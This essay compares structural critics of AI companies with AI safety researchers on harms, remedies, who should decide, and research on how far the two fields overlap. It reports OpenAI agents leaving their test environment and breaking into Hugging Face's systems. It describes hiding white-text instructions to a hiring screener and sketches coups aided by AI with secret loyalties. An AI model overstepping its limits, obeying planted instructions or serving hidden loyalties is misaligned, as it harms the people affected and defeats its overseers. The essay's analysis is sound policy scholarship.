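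The White House accord of 29 September supports Gebru much better. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the executives who signed the accord's voluntary safety standards, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies got the president's praise and took on no legal duties, which is very close to the self-policing Gebru describes. The accord is poor evidence of rules designed to exclude small competitors, because it is voluntary and can't exclude anyone.

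It is also doubtful that fear of extinction produced the accord, since President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, speaking to a Los Angeles conference through Huang's phone. The companies may simply have got the light regulation that they and Trump preferred.

Fundraising continued alongside the warnings. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in the same month that Altman supported a slowdown. Investors may have been attracted by the warnings, but the evidence fits equally well with investors ignoring them. Nvidia has profited greatly from the boom by selling chips, which people would buy whether or not they feared extinction.

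Gebru told Duran that the companies had increased their rhetoric about danger because they planned to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She then said they were using that rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. If the theory that the warnings are marketing explains both selling shares and not selling them, neither could count against it. The companies' internal messages would be a better test, because if a court obtained them, we could see whether marketing staff asked for more talk of danger or urged the executives to stop.

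### Attacks on effective altruism from the right

In 2026, effective altruism also has opponents who want fewer limits on AI companies. The Free Press Journal describes an essay by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and police forces. Sankar argues that effective altruism is the ideology behind the panic over AI, and that its followers want to take control of the technology away from ordinary Americans. Like many critics on the left, he uses Bankman-Fried as a warning about people who claim to be saving humanity.

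The similarity is mostly that both sides attack effective altruism. The New Republic, from the left, objects that it gives the rich a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power. Sankar objects that it threatens AI development. Gebru wants courts to hold AI companies liable, while Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. Gebru would welcome a law that made OpenAI pay for the damage its agents caused, but Sankar would probably dislike it.

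Trump's agreement that the danger is exaggerated doesn't make Gebru wrong. But AI Now judges warnings by whom they help, whatever the speaker intended, and the same standard applies to scepticism. When a famous computer scientist says the danger is overblown, an official who opposes regulation can quote her and leave out what she says about liability. Structural critics could make it harder to quote them selectively by speaking as Khlaaf does, who denies that the agents had minds and still calls for mandatory audits.

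Critics of corporate power don't have to doubt catastrophic risk either. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of billionaires, told a meeting in Washington in September that AI smarter than humans would escape human control. Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter, spoke at the same meeting and attacked the arrogance of the people building it.

In a late-2026 interview with CNN's Paula Newton, Gebru objected to presenting AI mainly as a matter of national security, an idea that appeals to politicians in both parties. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, she said this does not help society. The site summarises her concern as a worry that officials may then take decisions about AI out of public debate. If the government treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a defence secret, for example, the system logs that METR lacked might never become public, and outsiders would have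 no good way to decide between Khlaaf's account and Cotra's.

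## What each side wants done and who should decide

Structural critics and safety researchers could both support access to OpenAI's logs as a remedy. The two sides set out wider programmes within days of each other in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written "Stochastic Parrots" together, responded on 31 March in a statement from DAIR (2023).

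### The pause letter and the reply

| | The letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Propaganda, lost jobs, and machine minds that might replace us or take control of civilisation | Exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and power in a few hands |
| Who is responsible | Laboratories in an out-of-control race | Companies that choose to build and sell the systems for profit |
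| Remedy | A pause, safety rules with outside audits, new regulators, and tracking of large computing resources | Disclosure of training data and model design, accountable builders, and an end to exploitative labour practices |
| Who should be heard | Laboratories, independent experts and policymakers | The people most affected, such as immigrants, artists, gig workers and those who filter AI's output |

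The two groups agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted watermarks, hidden marks that let software recognise machine-made text and pictures. A text generator can, for example, pick words from a secret list slightly more often than chance would, so that anyone with the list can identify its text by counting those words. Both groups also thought that companies should be accountable for the harm their systems do, and that unelected technology executives shouldn't make the big decisions. The letter cites "Stochastic Parrots" in its first note.

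Gebru and her colleagues complained that the letter addressed none of AI's ongoing harms. That isn't quite right, since its signatories asked whether machines should flood us with propaganda and take our jobs. But the signatories did not mention data workers or taking people's words without consent. Gebru and her colleagues also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", because such phrases shift responsibility from the builders to the machine. Khlaaf made much the same complaint about the word "rogue" three years later.

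The letter is weakest on who should decide. Its signatories said the decision should not be left to executives, but then asked "AI labs and independent experts" to write the safety rules together. Mark Alfano, a philosopher commenting under Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, thought the real danger was losing control to the very rich, including Musk, who had signed. Still, the signatories were a mixed group that included Acemoglu, who had written *How AI Fails Us* with Crawford, and the campaigner Nicanor Perlas, who had won the Right Livelihood Award before Gebru did.

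The proposed pause had practical problems. The letter didn't explain how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, and a laboratory could have spent the six months buying chips for an even larger model. Andrew Sepielli, another commenter on Daily Nous, worried that developers who took the letter seriously would stop while reckless ones overtook them. The signatories answered that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause. In 2023 the laboratories didn't agree and governments didn't impose a moratorium. OpenAI held back a model in 2026 on the basis of its own tests.

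### What the critics would require

Disclosure lets outsiders look for the causes of a system's failures, though it doesn't forbid anything. Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest why face-analysis programs failed on darker-skinned women, but an auditor with the training data could have counted how many of their faces it included. Disclosure can conflict with safety. If a model can help people break into computers, publishing its full design may help them build another. The company could show the design only to a regulator, but then artists and job applicants would have to trust the regulator to look after their interests.

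Liability gives a company a reason to repair what an auditor finds. Suppose a faulty program costs 10,000 applicants $1,000 each, and the repair would cost $2 million. A company that never pays for the harm saves $2 million by leaving the fault alone. If it has to compensate everyone, it owes $10 million and will make the repair. But if only one applicant in ten discovers the fault and sues, it owes only $1 million, and ignoring the fault is cheaper again. So liability for hidden faults depends on disclosure. Liability also works poorly for disasters, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay more than that, even if it caused $5 trillion of damage.

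DAIR wants regulation against exploitative labour practices but does not list specific terms. For someone in Okinyi's job, the terms would presumably include an honest description of the material before signing, a lower quota, proper counselling and the right to bargain through a union. A rule that bound only direct employers would not cover most of this work, so the law would have to make OpenAI answerable for how its contractor in Nairobi treated workers.

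The critics also want systems built for a defined task. An engineer building a program to transcribe one language knows what goes in, what should come out and who will use it, so she can test it under those conditions and report how often it fails. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, connects this approach with conventional safety science and finds it in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which favoured narrow limits on data use and independent audits. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Mitchell and 15 co-authors use "generality debt" to describe the opposite habit, in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work grows.

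Programs with a narrow purpose aren't always well tested, though. The same authors point out that companies often sell programs for predicting crime or choosing employees without adequate evidence that the programs work.

Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station whose contributors decided how to use their recordings, is the critics' best example of community control of data. A consent box on a website covers only the use of data, and each person answers it alone. Te Hiku could turn down a large technology company on behalf of all its contributors, which gave them bargaining power that none of them had individually. But this requires an institution that people already trust to speak for them.

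### Mitchell's limits on agents and AGI

Mitchell has also argued that developers shouldn't build some systems at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, classify agents by how much control people hand over to the model:

| Type of agent | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
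| Router | When to take each of several set paths | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

They collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits increased with autonomy, but so did the risks to safety, security and privacy. A developer decides what code a less autonomous agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create an unforeseen security breach.

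Mitchell and colleagues add that steps that each look safe could combine to cause harm, and they compare this with instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's argument. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked the warning systems and found the mistake.

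The paper reviews claims and examples, so we can't use it to estimate how many more accidents full autonomy would cause. It is also unclear exactly what the ban would cover. Ordinary coding assistants write and run code too, and Mitchell and colleagues object only to agents that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a secure test environment might therefore be acceptable as long as it stays there, but OpenAI's agents did not stay in theirs.

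The paper on AGI discusses what researchers should aim for and describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. For example, researchers seem to agree because they use the same word for different goals, or they choose aims so vague that no experiment could prove them wrong. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and choose them with the people the technology will affect. They also recommend distributing computing power more evenly among those people.

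That last proposal would be hard for the researchers they address to carry out, because those researchers don't own the data centres. They also suggest that if the field needs a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is vaguer than most definitions of AGI, and OpenAI would say it is already pursuing it.

### What safety researchers would require

Safety researchers have concentrated on what a model is able to do, whatever its makers intend it for. A typical safety framework has these steps:

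1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It decides in advance what test result would be too dangerous.
3. Testers try to get the model to show the capability.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it or training it further.
5. Outsiders check the tests and the safeguards.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) report that the leading companies' frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and loss of control. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* proposes common benchmarks, audit methods and standards, as well as hardware-based controls, for the international network of AI safety institutes.

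Even the best testers can miss dangerous behaviour if it is rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a tester who runs it 50 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester who runs it 1,000 times still has a 37 per cent chance of missing the behaviour, and it takes about 3,000 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If customers then run the model a million times, it will do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times.

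That is one reason to limit training as well. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, but a regulator can count the chips beforehand, which is why the Future of Life Institute wanted authorities to track large pools of computing power. The number of chips is only a crude guide to what a model can do, as DeepSeek showed by matching a leading model with much less computing power. A pause gives testers and legislators time to catch up, but its value depends on how they use that time.

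### A hiring screener

Suppose a company sells several large employers a program that scores job applications and was trained on records of their past hires. Under the critics' proposals, the company would have to disclose those records. If most past hires were men, an auditor would know to check whether the program favours men. The company would also have to state what the scores are meant to predict, perhaps who will do the job well after a year, and show that they predict this for women and for people who write in African American English. Rejected applicants could sue if the program was faulty.

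The critics would have more trouble with a hiring screener that works as intended. An employer might want to avoid people likely to join a union, and an accurate program with well-documented data could identify them. Disclosure might expose this purpose, but stopping the practice would take a law or a veto for applicants, who have no organization like Te Hiku to use the veto for them.

Most safety frameworks wouldn't cover the screener, because it can't design a weapon or escape human control. Silva and Oduro found that most have no trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in employment or housing. The two exceptions they mention are Nvidia's framework, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and the AI company Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Safety testers are practised at attacking systems,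 so they could still find some faults, such as a way for an applicant to get top marks by hiding an instruction to the program in white text.

Nvidia is right to consider scale. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject her about once in 3,000 cases. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistake everywhere, all five will reject her one time in five. An audit of any single employer would show a 20 per cent error rate either way. A threshold based on how many people a program judges would bring the shared program to a regulator's attention, so the critics could usefully borrow thresholds.

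### An agent with internet access

If a frontier agent can browse the internet and write and run code for days without supervision, capability tests would probably reveal that it could break into other companies' computers. Crossing the threshold would then require the developer to isolate and monitor the agent and restrict who could use it. But the agent can do damage during the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Developers therefore need safeguards before they know whether the model has the dangerous capability.

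An agent could pass every one of these tests even if its developer had underpaid the labellers and used writers' work without asking, and even if the agent put thousands of people out of work. Most of the companies' frameworks have no threshold for any of this.

The critics would object to the agent much earlier, because doing whatever a user wants on the internet isn't a task with normal operating conditions. They would also make its developer liable for a break-in. Their proposals are less useful against a dangerous system with a clear purpose. A program that designs viruses has a defined task, and its makers can measure its performance, but the better it performs, the more harm it could do if misused. A capability threshold addresses that danger directly, whereas liability might come too late.

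Both sides would forbid running the agent on the open internet with nobody watching and no reliable way to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues, like safety researchers, want dependable override systems and methods for verifying that an agent can't escape the limits people set. Once these safeguards worked, a typical framework would let the company release the agent. Mitchell and colleagues would still oppose full autonomy because they see no clear benefit in it, although a company hoping to save on wages would see one.

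### Who chooses the thresholds?

Whoever writes a threshold decides which harms can stop a product. Silva and Oduro point out that companies design the frameworks containing these thresholds internally, without public deliberation or consultation with affected communities.

Politicians have tried to settle the matter by defining safety more broadly. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, included threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, called this kind of mixing "totally absurd". He has a point, since preventing extinction and making an image generator less biased take different skills and so call for different experts. But that difference doesn't settle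 which harms should be grounds for stopping a release.

The experts on catastrophic risk are also a close community. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how that community develops and maintains itself through four activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. By then the same community has influenced her career, her reading and her idea of good research.

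Ahmed and colleagues call this an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue its influence lasts because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

Their study deliberately excludes other communities, so it can't show that safety researchers are more insular than AI ethicists or economists. But it gives a reason to discount agreement among people who learned from the same forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. Publication would help a computer scientist elsewhere more than a labeller.

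Experts' research also limits what they can advise on. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race. This is partly due to the method, which gave each paper only one main subject and counted discrimination as part of ethics. Even so, a government that took advice only from these safety researchers would hear very little about racial discrimination.

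Seth Lazar, a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, and Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, addressed this problem in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023). According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, they argue that a technical agenda isn't enough to settle how to govern AI or what its makers should be accountable for. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats the machine and the people and institutions around it as one system and takes account of different groups' values. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* likewise argues that people should work out safety criteria where they use a system.

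Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that November for safety and ethics researchers. A summary by the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups a "notable omission" from much safety work, but says their precise role is still an open question.

### Would affected people rather leave it to experts?

Technical experts may be better placed to make some decisions about AI, even when those decisions affect everyone. A data labeller in Nairobi would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and she knows better than engineers do what reading violent text all day does to a person. But her work doesn't teach her whether an AI agent can break out of its test environment. Similarly, most airline passengers neither expect nor want to vote on how often mechanics inspect an engine.

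The speaker in a seminar described in ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* goes further, arguing that expected value gives policymakers decisive reason to assume that researchers who fear superintelligent AI are broadly correct. His reasoning is presumably that ignoring a true warning would do far more harm than heeding a false one. But policymakers who heed the warning must still choose among the experts' remedies, and the seminar summary acknowledges controversy within the field.

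Experts can also overlook some of the people they are supposed to protect. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of car safety, where engineers' mistaken assumptions about male and female bodies led to cars that killed women at much higher rates. Those engineers knew a great deal about crashes but needed other people to tell them what they had left out.

Ideally, experts would estimate a risk and the public would decide whether to accept it. An engineer might calculate that releasing an AI agent carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths. Whether cheaper software is worth that risk depends partly on who gets the software and who would die, and engineers have no special knowledge of what is fair. A company that sets its own risk threshold makes both judgements itself and also profits from the release.

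The reply therefore justifies relying on experts, but it does little to justify letting companies regulate themselves. It also relies on a guess about what affected people want. A public body could find out by choosing a few hundred people by lot, including data workers and rejected job applicants. They would question Gebru and a safety researcher, then decide which choices to delegate. They might well leave decisions about the agent to the experts but insist on a say in decisions about the screener.

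## How far apart the two fields are and where they meet

AI safety researchers and structural critics such as Gebru seldom write papers together. Two pairs of researchers have measured this gap, one by looking at who writes with whom and the other at how each field's papers treat the other field. But several safety researchers have started writing about how people lose power, a subject the structural critics took up first.

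### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted the 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety and the 2,959 that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics. The other 609 were mixed.

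They then labelled authors in the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1 per cent stayed within one field. Their percentages for each field imply that, of every 1,000 links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 joined one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would have joined people from different fields.

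These figures seem to have no separate category for mixed authors, although 51 per cent of the 4,564 people in the network had papers that matched both lists. Roytburg and Miller apparently either dropped these people's links or assigned each person to one side. If they dropped the links, the 83.1 per cent figure overstates the gap, because people who write about both subjects are the most likely to work with both groups.

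According to the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The results section gives a similar figure for authors instead of papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appear in 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. So most of the concentration that makes contact between the fields look fragile comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and it would occur even without a dispute between the fields.

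Their evidence on distance also suggests a moderate gap. 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were linked this way, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

All these results depend on keywords. Roytburg and Miller list "explainability" under safety and "human-in-the-loop" under ethics, though researchers in both fields use both terms. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords wrongly matched 41 per cent of the papers that weren't about safety and 56 per cent of those that weren't about ethics. The language model removed most of these mistakes, and its decisions about which papers to include matched those of human annotators more than 90 per cent of the time. But the study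 still used the keywords to assign each paper to a field. It also leaves out preprints, which many safety researchers rely on. And researchers can learn from each other's work without writing a paper together.

### How each field treats the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of ethics and safety papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything published since 2018 at that field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 safety papers.

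A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first was for how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions, and the second for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Counting 3 or 4 as high, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into four modes (19 papers had no full text and dropped out):

| Mode | Engages with the other field | Combines their ideas | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
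|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

More ethics papers than safety papers confront the other field (26 compared with six, in the last row). Safety papers are more likely to mention the other field (40 per cent do, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers), but usually in passing.

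The structural critics think that safety research helps AI companies do harm, so they have a reason to attack it. A safety researcher who considers ethics research worthwhile but less urgent can ignore it, which may be just as dismissive. This would explain the difference even if ethics researchers are no more quarrelsome. The study also excludes social media and the forums where many safety researchers argue.

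Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "radical confrontation" as an effort to discredit the other side, but a polite, careful rebuttal would get the same scores as an insult, so the label is harsher than what the scores measure. One of their examples is an ordinary disagreement about facts, in which a paper argues that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does.

The term "disengagement" has a similar problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they infer it from silence or a passing mention. A researcher who studies how delivery apps underpay their drivers and never mentions extinction hasn't refused to discuss it. The figure of 95.4 per cent for both fields together is good evidence that researchers specialise, but it doesn't measure hostility.

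The model's scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. Corrected for chance, their agreement with the model was 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on combining ideas. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons justified, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

The check included only 100 papers from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified 2 per cent of that group, it would have missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found. A random sample of 100 would still have had a 13 per cent chance of containing none of the missed papers.

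Papers that bridge the two fields discuss values more often than papers that don't. About three in ten bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a chatbot should follow, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. No bridging papers deal with making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of disengaged papers do.

### Safety researchers turn to the loss of power

Some safety researchers have been interested in incentives and competition since at least 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about "structural risk". More recent work describes how people could lose power to AI, or to whoever controls it, in ways that would be familiar to structural critics.

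**Accumulative risk.** Most writing on existential risk from AI is about what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the decisive kind, in which an extremely capable system abruptly kills or permanently cripples humanity. She contrasts this with an accumulative kind, which has roughly these stages:

1. Many AI systems each do limited damage, such as spreading false news or destabilising a market.
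2. The damage spreads between connected parts of society.
3. The different kinds of damage make one another worse, and society becomes less able to recover.
4. A shock that it could once have survived then causes a permanent collapse.

In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch everyone, and nobody can tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust their governments, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

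Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity ending. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of how a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread quickly, but weaker evidence that they lead to permanent collapse, because societies recovered.

**Gradual disempowerment.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needs neither a collapse nor a rebellious machine. Their argument has six steps:

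1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose this influence, and their votes and purchases count for less too.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
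5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when a company uses its profits to change the law.
6. People end up permanently unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to get food and shelter.

The best evidence for the third step comes from rentier states, whose governments depend largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to anyone else. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth if they are established first.

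*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection matters more for the latter, because if AI could do only a third of human work, governments and companies would still need people for the rest. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes mass unemployment, but surveillance and disinformation could weaken a society even if AI stopped improving.

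**AI-enabled coups.** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, are worried about deliberate seizures of power. They start from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to stay in power. Those people can refuse. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons could take their place, and Forethought lists three ways in which this would make a coup easier:

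- A leader could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to him.
- Somebody could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities.

The people most likely to attempt a coup would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and it could happen even in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues see the concentration of AI in a few projects as part of the danger, as does the AI Now Institute, though for different reasons. They promoted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum and an 80,000 Hours podcast, so concern about who controls AI is no longer confined to effective altruism's critics.

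### Have they adopted the structural account?

The four positions compare as follows:

| | Who has the power | Who loses | Compared with what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural critics | Companies and governments already have it | Mainly workers, minorities and people in poorer countries | A just society | Give affected people a say, through unions, consent, liability and community control |
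| Kasirzadeh | Nobody seizes it, but institutions weaken | Everyone, after rising inequality | A society that can recover from shocks | Regulators in each sector who share data, and central oversight of advanced AI |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People gradually lose it to systems that no longer need them | Humanity, eventually including the rich | Today's institutions, which work fairly well | Measure human influence, require human oversight, tax AI revenue and strengthen democracy |
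| Davidson and colleagues | A small group might seize it | Everyone outside the group | Today's limits on rulers | Rules against misuse, checks for secret loyalties, shared access and several suppliers |

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the structural account of how harm happens. In their story, as in Sandy's, nobody plans the terrible result. The coup that Davidson and colleagues describe requires someone to seize power deliberately, so it is closer to misuse. But structural power still explains why the head of an AI company, unlike a data worker, could attempt one.

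Kasirzadeh makes the most direct attempt to join the two sides. She thinks it is a mistake to treat discrimination or surveillance as separate from existential risk, because such harms could add up to a catastrophe. A structural critic might welcome this conclusion but dislike the reason for it. If surveillance matters because it could eventually help to end civilisation, a police camera that only makes life miserable for people on one housing estate is still a low priority.

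The critics have most to object to in the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which says that today's systems serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't intend to argue about whether these systems are just. This is a reasonable limit for one paper, since it is possible to warn about a future danger without judging present conditions. But the first step still makes a claim about how well the systems serve people, and a content moderator in Nairobi could question whether that claim includes workers like them.

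The second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests an answer. If institutions look after people partly because they need their work, they have always had less reason to look after anyone they could easily replace. Okinyi was in that position as a labeller. Their explanation of how everybody could lose power in the future therefore also explains why some people have so little now. Kulveit and colleagues haven't adopted the structural account, but they could accept this point without changing their conclusion.

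The remedies overlap less. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best systems with several groups, and governments to buy from several suppliers. That would make a coup harder, but it need not improve the terms on which companies buy data labelling from workers in Nairobi. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes and their role in important industries, which many structural critics would like. But Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people come to depend on such payments, the government gains power over them, a risk that critics who favour public ownership need to address.

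### A country that loses its call centres

Suppose 100,000 people in a poor country answer calls and label data for foreign companies. Each earns $4,000 a year and pays $600 of it in tax, so the government collects $60 million. When the workers strike, customers abroad notice within the hour, and the government pushes the companies to settle because it is losing revenue.

AI agents then take over the work. The companies build a data centre in the country and pay the government $80 million a year for the right to run it. The government is $20 million better off, while the workers have lost $400 million in wages. The workers ask for compensation, but they can't strike without jobs, and the government doesn't want to upset the companies.

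Both accounts predict that the workers will get little or nothing. Kulveit and colleagues would say this is because neither the companies nor the government needs the workers any more. A structural critic would say it is because the companies owned the technology and the workers had no right to refuse it, and would add that the harm began years earlier, when the workers had to accept whatever quota the companies set.

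The two accounts make different predictions if workers own the AI agents as a cooperative. The structural account predicts that most of the harm will disappear, because the people affected decide how to use the system and keep the income. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the harm to return, because a rival that leaves every decision to AI could act faster and charge less than a cooperative that consults its members. The members would then have to hand over control or lose their customers. We could look for early signs of this by checking how many worker-owned firms that use AI survive compared with ordinary competitors, and how much their members still decide.

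### The case for working together

One reason for the two fields to cooperate is that a safeguard designed by one can cause the harm that the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. The list of banned words that removed gay people's web pages from a training set was a similar mistake. An ethics researcher might have caught the problem by testing the list before anyone used it.

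The two fields could also learn methods from each other. Safety researchers study which parts of a model produce a given answer, and Roytburg and Miller think this could help auditors find the source of a bias. Ethics researchers know how to involve ordinary people in designing a system, which could help safety researchers who want AI to follow human values but haven't settled whose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no participatory methods in the safety papers.

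Cooperation would probably help most with public oversight, since neither side trusts companies to check themselves. Yet among papers that bridge the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss oversight, and only one of the 21 from ethics does. The two sides could campaign together for auditors with legal powers even if they disagree about longtermism.

### What the critics could lose

Structural critics have reason to fear that safety researchers will borrow their concerns and leave out their politics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "superficial co-optation", which they describe as using the other community's concerns as cover while keeping the same methods, priorities and commitments. For example, an AI company could publish a report on the danger of concentrated power and conclude that it must build AGI first, like the "good empire" in Hao's comparison.

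The data contain a hint of such borrowing. Papers that engage with the other field or combine its ideas with their own mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42 to 50 per cent, against 35), but they less often work on methods for making systems fairer (18 to 25 per cent, against 30). The individual differences aren't statistically significant after correction, and some of these papers come from ethics researchers, so the pattern is only a reason to look more closely.

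A joint project could also approve products that the critics want to stop. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared test in which a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treat different groups equally. A tenant-screening program could pass both parts and still leave Sandy unable to refuse it. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that tests help shape what AI systems appear to be, and that narrow tests can push other people's values aside. Safety funders have larger budgets, so they would probably pay for the shared test, and their idea of a good system might then become the standard for both fields.

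Working separately has advantages too. Two fields with different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake, and open confrontation can reveal whose evidence people have been ignoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept both points and recommend working together on particular problems without trying to merge the communities. Some critics may be wary of this advice because Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations.

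But the critics can't stop safety researchers from borrowing their vocabulary by staying away. Safety researchers already write about power, and without the critics they are more likely to leave out the people with the least power. Before joining a project, the critics could ask which findings would make the company change or cancel its product, and who outside the company could force it to. If a data worker's complaint could delay a release, the project would have adopted some of the critics' politics as well as their vocabulary.
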